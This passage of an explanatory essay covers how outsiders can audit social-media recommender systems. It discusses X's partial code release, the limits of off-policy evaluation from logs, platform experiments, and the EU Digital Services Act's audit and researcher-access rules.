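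Researchers had complained about this gap from the start. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the January release "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that people could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who tests other ways of ranking posts in simulated social networks, could not reproduce X's recommender without the model. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* concluded that outsiders could not verify whether X favours particular political content, although X had disclosed more than other social networks.

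The August release addresses part of this criticism, since researchers now have the signal weights and can train a ranker of the same design. But a ranker trained on synthetic data learns the preferences in that data, not those of real users. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the real training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers do. Narayanan goes further and argues that data matters much more than code, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two that share only an algorithm.

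### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Suppose a regulator asks what would happen if a platform showed more chess and less cooking. The platform could try it on users, or it could estimate the answer from logs of what the current policy showed. The second approach is called *off-policy evaluation*, and its basic method weights each record as in YouTube's training formula:

estimated reward = average of [π(a)/β(a)] × r

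As before, π is the new policy and β the logging policy; r is the recorded reward.

In a log of 1,000 recommendations, the old policy showed chess with a probability of 0.1 and cooking with a probability of 0.9. Users clicked 30 of the 100 chess videos and 180 of the 900 cooking videos, an average of 0.21 clicks per recommendation. The new policy would show each topic half the time, so a chess record has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 and a cooking record has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56. The estimate for the new policy is (30 × 5 + 180 × 0.56) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.25 clicks per recommendation. This is correct if users respond to each topic as they did before.

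The weights make the estimate less certain, because it relies heavily on 100 of the records. By a standard approximation, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

which is 360 here. For a single recommendation, that loss is acceptable.

Long sequences are much harder to evaluate. For ten recommendations in a row, the auditor must multiply ten ratios, so a session with ten chess videos gets a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The old policy would produce such a session once in ten billion sessions, and the new one about once in a thousand. The log will almost certainly contain none, but if it does contain one, that session will dominate the estimate. With these probabilities at every step, a million logged sessions are about as informative as 37 sessions collected under the new policy.

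Engineers can reduce the noise by keeping fewer ratios, capping them or filling the gaps with a model of how users respond, but each remedy may introduce bias. Auditors can therefore use logs to estimate the next click after a small change to a feed fairly reliably, but their estimates for weeks of use under a very different policy are much less reliable. This seriously limits audits of reward-trained recommenders, because their most worrying effects may take weeks to develop.

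### Why recorded probabilities matter

The method needs β, the probability with which the system chose each item. A platform can easily record β when it makes the choice, but reconstructing it later is difficult. If an auditor estimates a true probability of 0.1 as 0.05, the weight doubles, and if the same error occurs at each of ten steps, the product of the weights is about a thousand times too large. YouTube had to estimate these probabilities for its own training, and Kuaishou could not recover them for its old pipeline.

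Some systems have no useful probabilities to record. X's documentation describes a ranker that sorts posts by score and takes the top ones. Unless another part of the system adds randomness, each post has a probability of 1 or 0 for a given request. Weighting can't help with a post that had no chance of appearing, because the log contains no responses to it. A platform that wants its logs to support an audit must sometimes choose at random among acceptable items, which could exclude harmful videos.

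An auditor can use logs to settle many factual claims without any weighting. For example, they can calculate theme shares and streaks for the most exposed users, or check whether posts with a predicted 1% chance of being reported are reported 1% of the time. For similarity-based retrieval, the log should include the candidates that were not selected, since a record of what users saw can't show what retrieval left out. For a reward-trained policy, it should also include each part of the reward and the model version that made the choice.

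Auditors can't use logs to estimate an outcome that nobody recorded. If the platform stored clicks but never asked users about their sleep or mood, reweighting the clicks won't show whether the recommender affected either.

### The platform's own experiments

An experiment avoids the product of ratios because users get the new policy's recommendations for the whole period. A platform can randomly assign users to two versions of its feed and compare outcomes weeks later. Narayanan points out that only Twitter could know how much its boost for subscribers increased their reach, and only if it had run such a test.

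For a reward-trained feed, the most informative experiment would vary the reward. One group of users could receive a policy trained with the normal discount factor, and another a policy trained with a factor of zero. If surveys then showed that preferences changed more in the first group, the auditor would have evidence that rewarding later behaviour contributes to preference shifts. To test for user tampering, the auditor would also need to find out whether those shifts helped the policy earn its reward.

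An experiment that compares a reward-trained policy with a supervised model should train each on data from its own group of users. Many platforms train on all users' behaviour together, so the supervised model could learn from habits that the reward-trained policy had created in the other group. The experiment would then understate the difference between the two.

Auditors also need a list of every experiment the company ran, including unpublished ones, and the outcomes it planned to measure in each. A platform that ran twenty tests of a safety feature and disclosed only the best result could make a useless feature look effective. Auditors also can't tell from the code alone which users received which version. For instance, X's August code moves some posts by small accounts towards roughly fifteenth place in the feed, but Antipov notes that some of the settings depend on the user's experimental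 group.

### Independent audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, including those on disclosure in Article 27 and on risk in Articles 34 and 35. The platform must provide access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. If the opinion is not "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them.

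In principle, this gives an auditor enough access for most of the tests described here, but published audits have been narrower. EY's tests of recommenders, described earlier, concentrated on users' settings. A platform could pass such tests without its auditor learning what reward the policy maximises or whether a measure against repetition works for the most exposed teenagers.

An audit also needs a standard to test against. An auditor can easily test whether users can change a setting, but it is harder to define a pass mark for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risk. If a platform had to declare in advance, for example, that no more than one minor in a thousand would see 25 diet videos in any 50, its auditor could check the claim against the logs.

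### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 gives outsiders several routes to a platform's data.

- The Commission and national regulators can request data to monitor compliance. They can also require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender.
- *Vetted researchers* can apply for data that isn't public, in order to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, which for X, TikTok, YouTube and Meta is Ireland's.
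- Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions can get data that is already publicly accessible on the platform, without going through the vetting procedure.

The second route matters most for recommenders, but its detailed rules only took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of data include records of what users were shown and how they engaged with it, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of platforms' tests comparing versions of a feature. A strong application might be for a random sample of feed requests, with the candidates, their scores, the recorded probabilities, the user's responses and the experimental group, but no names.

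Even researchers' access to public data has led to disputes. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 concerned such access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act's transparency rules, including X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. Researchers can use public data to study what people post, but not to learn who saw each post or why, so it can't settle a claim about a recommender's policy. The Commission's investigators have gone further, using its powers to obtain internal documents and data from TikTok.

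### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

A platform can ask the regulator to change a vetted researcher's data request if it does not have the data, or if giving access may seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must do so within 15 days and propose another way to meet the purpose of the request.

Privacy is the best reason not to publish logs and trained models. A record of everything someone lingered on is highly personal even without a name, and Narayanan thinks Twitter could not have released its models without violating users' privacy. This objection applies mainly to publication, because an auditor can run tests inside the company's systems and take away only totals. Privacy is also not a reason to withhold signal weights or a discount factor, which contain no information about any individual.

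X's record also makes the secrecy argument look weaker. In January it withheld the signal weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget, and in August it published them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that its stated aim by then was to let people find out for themselves whether the system is fair and "why they see particular content". X also began testing a tool that shows people the labels that may limit the reach of their account or posts, but the tool doesn't show why an unlabelled post ranked low.

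Gaming is a more serious concern for the filters. If X published the exact score at which it treats a post as spam, spammers could aim just below it. For this reason, Twitter withheld the training code for most of its models that detect rule-breaking in 2023. Narayanan considered that a major omission, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts silently instead of removing them. The August code shows the filters' rules, but *What's missing* reports that several cutoffs are blanked out. An auditor with confidential access could test those cutoffs on real posts and publish the error rates without revealing the cutoffs to spammers.
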